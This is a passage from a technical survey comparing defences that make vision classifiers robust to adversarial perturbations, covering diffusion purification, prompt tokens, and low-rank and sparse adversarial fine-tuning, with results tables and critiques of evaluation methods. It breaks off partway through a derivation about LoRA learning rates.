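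Even 45.83% may be too high if an attacker can submit the same image repeatedly. If a purifier leads to the right label for an attacked image with probability 0.9 on each attempt, the chance that ten independent attempts all fail is $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, find that the usual single test underestimates this risk. They also argue that averaging gradients over all random runs can make an attack ineffective, and they target selected vulnerable runs instead.

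Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) go further in *DiffBreak* and question why purification should work at all. They argue that a gradient attack effectively targets the diffusion model, so the purifier itself produces adversarial images. They report that the defence "collapses" when they account for randomness and resubmission.

Researchers still have not agreed on how to test new purifiers. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) says that the treatment of randomness is debated. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) acknowledges that AutoAttack tends to overestimate the robustness of diffusion purifiers, but uses it with full gradients to allow comparison with adversarial training. *NADD* (2026) uses PGD with averaged gradients, but tests only 512 images because the attack requires so much computation. At an accuracy near 50%, a sample of that size has a margin of error of about four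 percentage points either way, which is as large as many of the improvements that papers in this area report.

Even small tests take considerable compute. In *Keep It Real* (2025), an attack on a weakened purifier with only nine denoising steps started from 64 correctly classified images and took two days on two A100 GPUs, or 1.5 GPU-hours per image. The estimated worst-case accuracy was 14.1%.

### Adversarial training of the purifier

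An off-the-shelf diffusion model has learned to remove only Gaussian noise. DiffPure relies on the added noise to drown out the attacker's perturbation, which works only if clean and attacked images look nearly alike once noisy. Li and colleagues instead fine-tune the diffusion model on attacked images and leave the classifier frozen. In simplified notation, their loss is

$$L=\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\epsilon+c_t\,\epsilon_a-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\big\|^2$$

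where $\epsilon$ is the Gaussian noise, $\epsilon_a$ is the adversarial perturbation, and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the diffusion model's prediction of what to remove from the noisy image $x_t$. Ordinary diffusion training has the same loss without $\epsilon_a$. The coefficient $c_t$ shrinks towards zero over the denoising process, as does the share of the perturbation left in $x_t$, so the model learns to remove it gradually.

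On CIFAR-10, this raised robust accuracy by an average of 4.4 points over DiffPure, with similar clean accuracy. Li and colleagues describe the result as competitive with adversarial training against the kinds of attack used in training, and much better against other kinds. The advantage on other kinds of attack is probably the best remaining argument for purification, because adversarially trained classifiers are often weak against them. Nie and colleagues cite figures in which a model trained against per-pixel attacks had 49.0% accuracy under such attacks but 4.8% under attacks that shift pixels spatially.

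*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) also proposes adversarial training of the diffusion model, on the grounds that the robustness of existing purifiers comes more from randomness than from removing the perturbation. The latest work applies purifiers to new kinds of input. For example, *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) purifies the full-resolution images that AI agents process.

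### The size and speed of the whole system

A denoiser can have more parameters than the frozen classifier behind it. The diffusion model that Carlini and colleagues use for ImageNet has 552 million parameters, compared with 305 million for the classifier, and is more than 100 times the size of the rank-32 LoRA update for ViT-B. It does not need retraining for a new classifier, and several classifiers can share one copy, but it has to run for every image.

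Smoothing multiplies this computation by the number of noisy copies. A prediction can use as few as ten, but Carlini and colleagues used 10,000 for each ImageNet certificate and 100,000 for each CIFAR-10 certificate. Their CIFAR-10 system processes 825 noisy copies per second on an A100 GPU, so one certificate takes about two minutes. On ImageNet, a single pass through the denoiser and classifier takes 1.5 seconds.

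DiffPure needs only one purified copy of each image, but producing it takes many denoising steps. On a V100 GPU, Nie and colleagues measured 10.56 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, compared with 0.055 seconds for the classifier alone. An ImageNet image took 17.14 seconds at the noise level they used for that dataset, 276 times as long as without purification.

Much of the time spent on denoising may be unnecessary. Li and colleagues found that a deterministic sampler with one denoising step reached 91.80% clean and 41.41% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 90.49% and 45.83% for the usual random sampler with 100 steps.

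## Prompt tokens inside vision transformers

Prompt tokens don't require a second network to run before the classifier, as a denoiser does, because the classifier's own attention layers process them along with the image. Eskandar and colleagues adversarially trained such tokens, together with the layer that turns image patches into tokens, on a vision transformer with standard pretraining. Their method, ADAPT, trains about 1% as many parameters as full adversarial fine-tuning, but its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 16 to 17 points lower.

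### Tokens at the input layer and at every layer

When prompt tokens are added only at the input layer, every step inside the network remains the same as after pretraining. Eskandar and colleagues describe this as running the same feature extractor on a different sequence.

ADAPT instead gives every layer its own trained vectors, a design from language modelling described in *Prefix-Tuning* (2021). In self-attention, each token's output is an average of all tokens' values, weighted by how well its query matches their keys. ADAPT's vectors add keys and values but no queries, so they produce no outputs and the sequence keeps its length. The deep version of Jia and colleagues' method inserts full tokens instead.

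Let $o$ be the attention output for an image token with query $q$ before the prompt is added. With $m$ prompt keys $k'_i$ and values $v'_i$, and leaving out the usual scaling of the scores, the output becomes

$$o'=(1-\alpha)\,o+\sum_{i=1}^{m}\alpha_i v'_i,\qquad \alpha_i=\frac{e^{q\cdot k'_i}}{\sum_j e^{q\cdot k_j}+\sum_l e^{q\cdot k'_l}},\qquad \alpha=\sum_i\alpha_i$$

The prompt thus shrinks the original output and adds a term that depends on the query, as *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) points out. A ViT-B with 16-pixel patches has 197 tokens for a 224 by 224 image. If eight prompt keys are added and all keys score the same, the prompt's share of the attention, $\alpha$, is 8/205, or about 4%. To take half the attention, each prompt key would need a score about 3.2 higher than the original 197 keys.

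The formula also shows why a prompt has trouble blocking an attack. For a fixed $\alpha$, the prompt shrinks the attacker's change to $o$ and the useful signal by the same factor, $1-\alpha$. The perturbation also reaches the next layer through the residual connection, which bypasses the attention block. Any real protection has to come from the added term, which the attacker can also influence by changing $q$.

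Both placements work roughly like this in the first layer, but they differ from the second layer on. By the second layer, input-layer tokens have mixed with the image patches, so an attacker who perturbs the patches also changes the prompt's later keys and values. With tokens at every layer, those keys and values are constants that the attacker cannot change. Training can also set them separately for each layer, which is what Eskandar and colleagues mean when they say that the second placement modifies the feature extractor. Strictly, both placements change the features the network computes for an image, but input-layer tokens affect later layers only through what the frozen earlier layers compute from them.

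Making the input prompt longer does not always compensate for prompting only at the input. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) constructs a frozen one-layer transformer and two short sequences that share a token, and proves that no input prompt of any length makes the model produce the required outputs for both. The shared token has the same query in both sequences, so the prompt adds the same terms to its attention sums each time. The theorem concerns exact outputs from a single layer, so it suggests that a 12-layer classifier could have similar difficulty but does not prove it. In language experiments, *Prefix-Tuning* also found that performance dropped significantly when only the input embeddings were trainable.

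### The ADAPT training step

Prompt tokens trained on clean images do not make a standard model robust. In *Revisit Visual Prompt Tuning* (2025), the accuracy of such models on CIFAR-100 fell sharply under PGD. Tokens trained on attacks against the unprompted model fail as well, as the earlier PGD results showed. ADAPT therefore computes every attack on the model with its current prompt:

1. Run PGD through the complete prompted model $f(\theta_p,\cdot)$ to find an attacked version $x'_p$ of each image $x$.
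2. Compute a loss on the clean image and another on the attacked image.
3. Update the prompt tokens $\theta_p$, the patch embedding and the head, and leave all other weights frozen.

The total loss is

$$L=L_{\text{CE}}\big(f(\theta_p,x),y\big)+\lambda L_{\text{adv}}$$

where $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the cross-entropy and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the adversarial part. Eskandar and colleagues tried two choices for $L_{\text{adv}}$. ADAPT-CE uses the cross-entropy between the prediction for $x'_p$ and the correct label. ADAPT-KL uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, between the predictions for $x'_p$ and $x$. This second term does not involve the label, so it is small whenever the two predictions agree, even if both are wrong. ADAPT-KL has the same general form as TRADES.

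### How close ADAPT comes to full fine-tuning

The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a ViT-B, with every attack computed on the complete model. C&W here means PGD with a loss that directly compares the correct class's score with that of the highest-scoring incorrect class.

| Method | Trained parameters | Clean | PGD-10 | C&W | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAPT-CE | 820,000 | 79.05% | 38.27% | 35.94% | 19.90% |
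| ADAPT-KL | 820,000 | 68.43% | 40.21% | 35.90% | 18.05% |
| Full fine-tuning, standard loss | 86 million | 82.42% | 53.41% | 46.67% | 34.77% |
| Full fine-tuning, TRADES | 86 million | 84.02% | 54.19% | 47.45% | 36.48% |

ADAPT-CE is the better of the two versions. ADAPT-KL scores two points higher under PGD-10, but its clean accuracy is more than ten points lower and it does slightly worse under AutoAttack.

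Eskandar and colleagues call ADAPT's robust accuracy competitive with full fine-tuning. Under PGD-10, ADAPT-CE has 71% of the TRADES model's robust accuracy, which gives the claim some support. The claim is hard to defend under AutoAttack, where the share falls to 55% and ADAPT-CE's accuracy is 19.90%, only ten points above that of a classifier that always gives the same answer.

The absolute AutoAttack figures in this paper are doubtful, but the gap between the methods looks more dependable, at 15.9 points under PGD-10 and 16.6 under AutoAttack. Hua and colleagues, who also started from a standard ViT-B, found a similar gap of 19 points between prompt tokens and full fine-tuning under PGD-10.

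Other datasets and model sizes give much the same result. Each cell below shows clean accuracy followed by accuracy under PGD-10.

| Dataset and model | ADAPT-CE | ADAPT-KL | Full fine-tuning, TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ViT-B | 60.20% / 22.15% | 50.63% / 21.77% | 65.50% / 32.89% |
| Imagenette, ViT-B | 59.95% / 31.34% | 63.16% / 37.61% | 82.40% / 53.40% |
| CIFAR-10, ViT-S | 73.70% / 34.33% | 63.37% / 36.10% | 81.10% / 51.71% |
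| CIFAR-10, ViT-L | 80.79% / 39.49% | 69.98% / 41.16% | 83.88% / 54.67% |

Imagenette is the least favourable case. Tokens trained with TRADES against the unprompted model had 89.32% clean accuracy there, but only 9.04% under PGD-10. ADAPT raised PGD-10 accuracy to at most 37.61% and lowered clean accuracy by 26 points. Full fine-tuning did better on both measures.

A larger backbone slightly narrows the PGD-10 gap between ADAPT-CE and full fine-tuning, from 17.4 points with the small ViT-S to 15.2 with the large ViT-L. At that rate, a larger backbone alone would not close the gap.

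### The same tokens spread over more layers

Putting prompt tokens at every layer usually adds parameters, so a better result could come from the extra parameters rather than the placement of the tokens. To separate the two effects, Eskandar and colleagues fixed the total at 96 tokens and divided them among the first $k$ layers. Every version in the table trains about 81,000 parameters, including the head, and leaves the patch embedding frozen.

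| Layers with tokens | Tokens per layer | Clean accuracy | PGD-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 27.33% | 18.34% |
| 2 | 48 | 32.74% | 21.07% |
| 4 | 24 | 40.03% | 24.83% |
| 6 | 16 | 40.78% | 25.49% |
| 8 | 12 | 41.14% | 25.68% |
| 12 | 8 | 40.24% | 25.17% |

Changing where the prompts are placed raises robust accuracy by seven points without adding parameters, and nearly all of the gain comes from the first four layers. Jia and colleagues similarly found that prompts in early layers mattered more for clean accuracy than prompts in late ones.

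Eskandar and colleagues take the result as support for their view that the fragile feature extractor has to change. The clean accuracies suggest that robust accuracy rose simply because spreading the tokens over more layers produced a better classifier. The share of correct predictions that survive the attack did not rise: it is 67% with all 96 tokens in one layer and 62% with them spread over eight. All six models are also poor classifiers, so it is uncertain how far the pattern carries over to stronger ones.

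### The patch embedding

Prompt tokens enter the network after the patch embedding and cannot affect it. In ViT-B, the patch embedding multiplies the 768 pixel values of each 16 by 16 colour patch by a matrix $E$. A perturbation $\delta$ of the patch therefore changes its embedding by $E\delta$, whatever the prompt.

Training $E$ can reduce the attacker's influence at this point. Consider two filters (rows of $E$) over four neighbouring pixels, with weights $(1,1,1,1)$ and $(1,-1,1,-1)$. With a budget of 8 on the 0 to 255 scale, an attacker can shift either output by up to $4\times 8=32$. A bright area that is 40 above the average gives the first filter an output of 160, too large for the attack to change its sign. A faint alternating texture of strength 5 gives the second filter an output of 20, which the attack can turn into −12. Adversarial training of $E$ can lower the second filter's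 weights, but a prompt cannot change them.

In the ablations on CIFAR-10, the patch embedding made a large difference:

| Trained part, besides the head | Parameters | Clean, ADAPT-CE | PGD-10, ADAPT-CE | PGD-10, ADAPT-KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens at the input layer | 19,000 | 44.72% | 15.24% | 9.54% |
| Tokens at every layer | 230,000 | 67.45% | 26.75% | 29.25% |
| Tokens at every layer and patch embedding | 820,000 | 79.05% | 38.27% | 40.21% |

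Adding the patch embedding raised the robust accuracy of ADAPT-CE by 11.5 points and its clean accuracy by 11.6. The share of correct predictions that remained correct under PGD-10 also rose from 40% to 48%, so in this case the model became more resistant relative to its clean accuracy.

About 72% of the parameters ADAPT trains belong to the patch embedding, an original layer of the pretrained network. The patch embedding has 590,592 parameters, and the prompt tokens, 25 in each of the 12 layers, have 230,400. Another variant in the ablations, with about 600,000 trained parameters, reached 29.44% accuracy under PGD-10 with the cross-entropy loss. Given that total, it could have trained only the patch embedding and, at most, tokens at the input layer, yet it did better than the variant that trained tokens at every layer but not the patch embedding.

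The early position of the patch embedding is probably more important than its size. The patch embedding has as many parameters as 64 extra tokens in every layer, which could explain part of the gain, but more tokens seem to add little robustness. Going from 8 to 25 tokens in each of the 12 layers raised clean accuracy from 40.24% to 67.45%, but accuracy under PGD-10 only from 25.17% to 26.75%.

### Tokens that the attacker does not know

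Pulfer, Belousov and Voloshynovskiy (2025), in *Robustness Tokens*, take a different approach and keep the tokens secret. They add ten tokens at the input layer of DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels, and freeze everything else. Training maximises

$$\cos\big(\varphi([r,x]),\varphi(x)\big)+\cos\big(\varphi([r,x']),\varphi(x)\big)$$

where $r$ stands for the tokens, $\varphi$ for the frozen feature extractor, and $x'$ for an image attacked without the tokens. The first term keeps the features of clean images unchanged, and the second moves the features of attacked images back towards the clean ones. Because the loss uses no labels, the same tokens can serve several tasks.

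The tokens raised the base model's ImageNet accuracy from 0.0% to 50.0% under PGD and from 0.9% to 46.4% under AutoAttack, while clean accuracy fell by only 0.3 points, to 83.1%. Pulfer and colleagues offer a partial explanation. Large transformers contain a few internal values that are far larger than the rest. In DINOv2, the attack sharply reduced these values, and the tokens restored them.

Pulfer and colleagues computed all of these attacks, which they call white-box, on the model without its tokens. The first-layer tokens that Eskandar and colleagues trained in the ordinary way also looked robust to attacks computed without them, but not when the attack included them. The secret tokens had the same kind of training, so they would probably fail too once an attacker knew them. The PGD attacks were also milder than their 8/255 limit suggests, because a second limit on image quality, a signal-to-noise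 ratio of at least 40 decibels, held the root-mean-square change to about 2.55/255.

Keeping the tokens secret may offer little protection, because they are easy to imitate. Training used 1,600 images and levelled off in under 200 steps. Pulfer and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train similar tokens and use them to compute a better attack. They note that the defender can vary the number of tokens, the layers and the training settings, but they leave open how well an attacker could guess these choices.

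Recent work on adversarially trained prompts has mostly focused on CLIP, as in *TAPT* (2025) and *Learning What Not to Learn* (2026). The method in the second paper is also called ADAPT but is unrelated to the ADAPT of Eskandar and colleagues. For image-only transformers, Wang and colleagues compare their sparse update with LoRA and full fine-tuning, but not with prompt tokens.

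## Low-rank, adapter and sparse weight updates in vision transformers

LoRA and sparse updates change the transformer's weight matrices, which prompt tokens leave as they were after pretraining. Starting from a standard backbone, these updates have come much closer than prompt tokens to matching full adversarial fine-tuning. On CIFAR-10 with ViT-B, the best of them are within about 1.5 points of full fine-tuning under AutoAttack, while prompt tokens were about 16 points behind. Results on harder datasets conflict. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, plain LoRA was about four points below full fine-tuning in one paper and ten points below in another.

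### Layer normalisation in standard and robust models

FullLoRA grew out of a comparison between two sets of weights. Yuan and colleagues trained ViT-B on CIFAR-10 with and without attacks and computed the average absolute value of each kind of parameter in all 12 layers. The two models differed most in layer normalisation, an operation that comes before every attention block and every MLP. It rescales each token's vector $x$:

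$$\mathrm{LN}(x)=\alpha\odot\frac{x-\mu(x)}{\sigma(x)}+\beta$$

Here $\mu(x)$ and $\sigma(x)$ are the mean and standard deviation of the vector's own entries, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are a learned scale and bias. Plain LoRA freezes $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and Yuan and colleagues argue that the low-rank matrices then struggle to make up for the difference. Their module, LNLoRA, therefore has its own trainable layer normalisation:

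$$h=Wx+BA\cdot\mathrm{LN}(x)$$

The frozen matrix $W$ still receives the original $x$, and only the low-rank part receives the normalised version.

This change has a cost. After training, plain LoRA can merge $BA$ into $W$, but LNLoRA cannot. Writing out the added term for a vector of width $d$ shows why:

$$BA\cdot\mathrm{LN}(x)=\frac{1}{\sigma(x)}\,BA\,\mathrm{diag}(\alpha)\Big(I-\tfrac1d\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top\Big)x+BA\beta$$

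Everything here except $x$ and $\sigma(x)$ is fixed once training ends. Because $\sigma(x)$ differs from token to token, the first part can't be merged into $W$ or the second into the layer's bias, so no single matrix can replace the module. Yuan and colleagues describe the extra computation as negligible.

Judging by the same equation, the new normalisation seems to add little capacity. The matrix that multiplies $x$ has a rank of at most $r$, as in plain LoRA. The normalisation adds only the division by $\sigma(x)$ and the constant vector $BA\beta$. The query, key and value matrices and the first MLP matrix already receive normalised inputs, so $\sigma(x)$ probably varies little there. LNLoRA may help mainly by making the low-rank matrices easier to train.

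The comparison of weights is also weaker evidence than it looks. An average absolute value stays the same when entries change sign or exchange magnitudes, so a weight matrix could change completely without affecting the average. Layer-normalisation scales are usually much larger than weight-matrix entries, so the same relative change produces a larger absolute difference.

Yuan and colleagues got poor results on CIFAR-10 when they trained only small parts of ViT-B. Training only the scales and biases of the layer normalisations gave 35.64% clean accuracy and 20.97% under AutoAttack, while training only the patch embedding gave 41.14% and 15.13%. Each of these updates has about 40,000 parameters, but their small size does not fully explain the poor results. Aurora, which factorises weight updates even more compactly than LoRA, reached 39.87% under AutoAttack with 90,000 parameters.

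### Placement and rank

FullLoRA puts LNLoRA modules in the patch embedding, attention blocks, MLPs and head. Yuan and colleagues tested which design choices mattered by adding them one at a time to plain LoRA, with the rank fixed at 32.

| Modules | Trained parameters | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention and MLP (plain LoRA) | 4.72 million | 84.11% | 45.13% |
| Attention, MLP and head | 4.74 million | 84.36% | 45.59% |
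| Attention, MLP and patch embedding | 4.74 million | 84.21% | 45.67% |
| All four places | 4.77 million | 85.55% | 46.26% |
| All four, with layer normalisation (FullLoRA) | 4.85 million | 87.12% | 46.94% |

The two extra places raised robust accuracy by 1.13 points, and layer normalisation added another 0.68. Over five runs, FullLoRA's AutoAttack result had a standard deviation of 0.09 points, so these gains are probably larger than the noise if the other variants are equally stable.

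A higher rank is a much more expensive way to gain accuracy. The next table varies the rank of FullLoRA on the same task.

| Rank | Trained parameters | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.27 million | 84.52% | 45.10% |
| 16 | 2.46 million | 85.93% | 45.82% |
| 32 | 4.85 million | 87.12% | 46.94% |
| 64 | 9.62 million | 86.82% | 47.12% |

FullLoRA at rank 8 performs about as well as plain LoRA at rank 32, at roughly a quarter of the size. Raising the rank from 32 to 64 adds 4.8 million parameters and gains only 0.18 points, while the two extra places gained over a point with about 50,000 parameters. At rank 64, FullLoRA is still 1.14 points below full fine-tuning, and raising the rank further seems unlikely to close the gap.

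Ordinary fine-tuning appears to need a lower rank than adversarial training. *LoRA Enhanced Contrastive Learning with SAS Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on clean images and that ranks above 4 brought no benefit. The data and task differ, so the contrast is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that adversarial training has to change the pretrained weights in more directions.

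### FullLoRA against full fine-tuning

Across five datasets, FullLoRA recovered between half and two-thirds of the robust accuracy that plain LoRA lost compared with full fine-tuning, as measured on ViT-B under AutoAttack.

| Dataset | Full fine-tuning | Plain LoRA | FullLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 48.26% | 45.13% | 46.97% |
| CIFAR-100 | 27.49% | 22.53% | 25.80% |
| TinyImageNet | 22.07% | 18.42% | 20.80% |
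| Imagenette | 67.60% | 60.00% | 64.02% |
| ImageNet | 47.39% | 42.32% | 45.17% |

The Imagenette figures come from 500 test images, so each has a margin of error of about four points. The ImageNet figures are high for a task with 1,000 classes, perhaps because the backbone was pretrained on the same dataset.

The three methods ranked in the same order on two other backbones. On the smaller ViT-S, full fine-tuning reached 46.22%, FullLoRA 44.95% and plain LoRA 41.37%. The order also held when Yuan and colleagues replaced the standard loss with MART, which gives more weight to misclassified examples. With MART on CIFAR-10, full fine-tuning reached 49.02%, FullLoRA 47.66% and plain LoRA 46.01%.

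Other groups have not reproduced FullLoRA's advantage over plain LoRA. *Hyper Adversarial Tuning for Boosting Adversarial Robustness of Pretrained Large Vision Models* (Lv, Cao and colleagues, 2024) compares the two methods on CIFAR-10. FullLoRA was 2.3 points better under PGD-20, but under AutoAttack it reached 47.14%, compared with 47.25% for plain LoRA and 48.55% for full fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues found that LNLoRA gained 0.44 points over LoRA on ViT-B and nothing on Swin-B. FullLoRA's advantage may therefore depend on the training settings. All three papers report a small gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning on CIFAR-10.

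Lv and colleagues report a rank of 16 and 9.36 million trained parameters for LoRA. Rank 16 in the query, key, value and MLP matrices would add only 2.36 million, so their LoRA was probably larger than the stated rank implies. Yuan and colleagues' FullLoRA with rank 64 has a similar parameter count and almost the same accuracy, 47.12%.

### Training the weights with the largest gradients

Wang and colleagues call their sparse update SAFT, short for sparse adversarial fine-tuning. It has three steps:

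1. Run one epoch of adversarial training and record the average absolute gradient of each weight.
2. Select the 5% of weights with the largest averages, looking only in the attention and MLP matrices.
3. Fix this selection and run adversarial training, updating only the selected weights.

The idea comes from measuring gradients in ViT-B during adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, 5% of the weights accounted for 67.7% of the total absolute gradient. The share was 61.88% on CIFAR-100 and 63.59% on TinyImageNet. It was lower, at 43.15%, in a ResNet-50.

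Under AutoAttack, SAFT beat LoRA in every experiment below and full fine-tuning in one.

| Dataset and model | Full fine-tuning | LoRA, rank 32 | SAFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ViT-B | 41.16% | 38.63% | 41.61% |
| CIFAR-10, ViT-S | 40.53% | 34.97% | 38.47% |
| CIFAR-10, Swin-B | 35.92% | 29.85% | 33.20% |
| CIFAR-100, ViT-B | 22.58% | 19.76% | 21.80% |
| TinyImageNet, ViT-B | 14.92% | 4.89% | 14.34% |

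Wang and colleagues report a remaining gap of about one point on ViT-S and Swin-B, but under AutoAttack the gap is 2.1 points on ViT-S and 2.7 on Swin-B. SAFT's results also depend on the loss. With MART on ViT-B, it reached 40.50%, compared with 44.73% for full fine-tuning.

When Wang and colleagues reduced the share of weights that SAFT trains from 5% to 1%, accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 fell only from 41.61% to 40.82%. This was still higher than LoRA's accuracy, even though LoRA trained several times as many parameters, so having too few trained parameters cannot explain LoRA's lower accuracy in their experiments.

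Small updates also did better than full fine-tuning on images from outside the training distribution. On CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected test set for the same ten classes, accuracy under PGD-20 was 28.20% for SAFT, 27.10% for LoRA and 25.05% for full fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues suggest that SAFT reduces robust overfitting, in which a model becomes more robust on its training images but less robust on new ones. The CIFAR-10.1 results fit this explanation for SAFT, and possibly for LoRA too.

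### Does it matter which weights are selected?

To test the selection, Wang and colleagues trained 5% of the weights chosen in four different ways, with the same training schedule each time.

| Weights selected by | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 52.32% | 11.92% |
| Largest absolute value | 38.32% | 22.18% |
| Largest gradient on clean images | 54.33% | 25.36% |
| Largest gradient on attacked images (SAFT) | 82.55% | 44.41% |

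The selections based on clean and attacked images shared 30.94% of their weights, yet the results differed by 19 points. Wang and colleagues conclude that the selected weights are specific to robustness. The selections for any two of the four attacks they tried overlapped by at least 82.82%.

However, the comparison favours SAFT in a way that has nothing to do with robustness. If $S$ is the set of trained weights, $g_i$ the gradient of weight $i$ and $\eta$ the learning rate, one step of gradient descent lowers the loss by approximately

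$$\eta\sum_{i\in S}g_i^2$$

Selecting the weights with the largest gradients makes this sum as large as possible. A random 5% of the weights would account for only about 5% of the sum over the whole network, so training them at the same learning rate would be far slower. The random selection's clean accuracy of 52.32% suggests the model had not finished learning the task. A fair comparison would tune the learning rate for each selection.

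In another experiment with a similar weakness, Wang and colleagues set 5% of the weights in a fully fine-tuned model to zero. Removing the weights with the largest gradients lowered accuracy under PGD-20 from 43.60% to 3.70%, while removing a random 5% lowered it only to 39.48%. But removing the large-gradient weights also lowered clean accuracy from 85.04% to 29.82%, so they were important for classification in general. Resetting them to their pretrained values instead would have shown how much of the robustness came from fine-tuning them.

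The selection also becomes outdated during training. When Wang and colleagues recomputed the gradients, the new top 5% shared 95.65% of its weights with the original selection after one epoch, but only 55.73% after ten. By the end the overlap was 57.58%, so more than 40% of the weights being trained were no longer in the top 5%. Wang and colleagues take this to mean that a smaller, stable core of weights is responsible for the robustness, which would fit the good result with 1%. Many different selections might also work if each received enough training. Wang and colleagues did not test whether updating the selection helps.

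### Is robustness sparse or low-rank?

Wang and colleagues conclude from these results that the changes needed for robustness are "sparse rather than low-rank". A sparse matrix need not be low-rank, and a low-rank matrix need not be sparse. The identity matrix of size 768 has only 0.13% nonzero entries but full rank, while a matrix of all ones has no zeros and rank 1. If adversarial training needed an update like the identity matrix, SAFT could make it easily and LoRA could not.

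But an update can be both sparse and low-rank. For a matrix $W$ with input $x$, the gradient of the weight in row $i$ and column $j$ is $g_i x_j$, summed over tokens, where $g_i$ is the gradient at output $i$. If a few inputs $x_j$ are consistently much larger than the rest, the largest gradients will cluster in those columns. An update confined to 38 of the 768 columns would cover 5% of the weights and have a rank of at most 38, close to the rank of 32 that Wang and colleagues used for LoRA. They do not report the rank of SAFT's updates, which would help settle the question.

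Their main additional evidence comes from DoRA, a variant of LoRA that splits each column of a weight matrix into a length, which it trains directly, and a direction, which it trains through a low-rank update. On CIFAR-10 with ViT-B, DoRA reached 40.29% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 38.63% for LoRA and 41.61% for SAFT. Wang and colleagues argue that DoRA falls short of SAFT because its directional update is still low-rank.

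The result is harder to interpret than this. DoRA replaces $W$ with $(W+BA)D$, where the diagonal matrix $D$ sets the length of each column. The total change is

$$(W+BA)D-W=W(D-I)+BAD$$

The term $W(D-I)$ can have full rank, so DoRA is not strictly a low-rank update. It closed more than half the gap between LoRA and SAFT with about 0.1 million extra parameters. This could mean that a small departure from the low-rank constraint is very useful, or that the column lengths made training easier.

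Theory gives some idea of how restrictive a low rank is. Zeng and Lee (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation*, begin with a network of $L$ square linear layers whose combined effect is the product $W_L\cdots W_1$. Suppose that the target is a single matrix $\overline W$, and let $E=\overline W-W_L\cdots W_1$ be the change required. If every layer receives a LoRA update of rank $R$, the smallest possible error is

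$$\min\Big\|\prod_{l=1}^{L}(W_l+\Delta W_l)-\overline W\Big\|_2=\sigma_{RL+1}(E)$$

where $\sigma_i(E)$ is the $i$th largest singular value of $E$, a measure of its strength in its $i$th most important direction. The result requires certain matrices to be invertible. It shows that the ranks of the layers add up. Twelve layers of width 768 with rank 32 can reproduce the 384 strongest directions of $E$, and with rank 64 they can reproduce all 768.

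A transformer is more demanding because it has nonlinear steps between its layers. Zeng and Lee prove that, under mild conditions, LoRA with a rank of half the embedding width can turn one transformer into any other of the same size. For ViT-B, that rank is 384, twelve times the usual 32. But the theorem covers every possible target, while adversarial fine-tuning needs to reach only one of many robust models, which may be much closer to the pretrained one. The theorem also guarantees only that suitable matrices exist, not that training would find them.

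Lv and colleagues provide the strongest evidence against the claim. They trained ViT-B on CIFAR-10 with four adversarial losses. The figures are AutoAttack accuracies.

| Loss | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 48.55% | 47.25% |
| MART | 47.15% | 47.18% |
| TRADES | 48.09% | 49.07% |
| DKL | 49.21% | 50.40% |

DKL, like TRADES, penalises differences between the predictions for clean and attacked images. LoRA matched full fine-tuning with one loss and beat it with two, so a low-rank update can be enough on CIFAR-10. Wang and colleagues instead found LoRA 3.4 points below full fine-tuning under TRADES and 6.7 points below under MART. Their experiments show that updating a small selection of weights can work well, but not that low rank is what limits LoRA.

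### Why results for plain LoRA conflict

Four papers have compared LoRA with full adversarial fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, starting from a standard ViT-B. The gap in the last row is measured under PGD-10 for Hua and colleagues and under AutoAttack for the other three.

| Setting | Yuan and colleagues | Lv and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Hua and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image size | 32 pixels | 32 pixels | 32 pixels | 224 pixels |
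| LoRA rank | 32 | 16 (stated) | 32 | 16 |
| Trained parameters in LoRA | 4.72 million | 9.36 million | 4.7 million | 0.59 million |
| Learning rate, full fine-tuning | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.04 | tuned |
| Learning rate, LoRA | 5 | 0.1 | 0.04 | tuned |
| LoRA's gap to full fine-tuning | 3.1 points | 1.3 points | 2.5 points | 2.8 points |

Hua and colleagues adapted only the query and value matrices and trained an eighth as many parameters as Yuan and colleagues, yet their gap is similar, and no larger. Their LoRA result was much worse on Caltech-256, where training failed. The table does not show whether a higher rank or more adapted matrices would have prevented the failure.

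The TinyImageNet results are harder to reconcile. Yuan and colleagues report 18.42% for LoRA and Wang and colleagues report 4.89%, even though both used rank 32 and 40 epochs and their LoRA modules have the same number of parameters.

Image size may explain little of the difference. Wang and colleagues used 64-pixel images and Yuan and colleagues report using 224-pixel images, but the latter's actual inputs were probably much smaller. Their full fine-tuning took almost exactly twice as long on TinyImageNet as on CIFAR-10, which has half as many training images, so each image took about the same time. A 224-pixel image produces about three times as many tokens as one of their CIFAR-10 images and should take about three times as long, as the Imagenette images did.

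Wang and colleagues unconvincingly attribute LoRA's failure on TinyImageNet to the distance between the new task and the pretraining data. TinyImageNet is made of downsized ImageNet images, and their backbone was pretrained on ImageNet. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are further from the pretraining data, yet LoRA did not collapse on either.

The learning rate is a more plausible cause. Let $G$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the merged matrix $W+BA$, which has $k$ inputs. The gradient with respect to $B$ is $GA^\top$. Since $B$ starts at zero, the first step of gradient descent leaves $A$ unchanged and changes the merged matrix by

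$$\Delta W=-\eta\,GA^\top A$$

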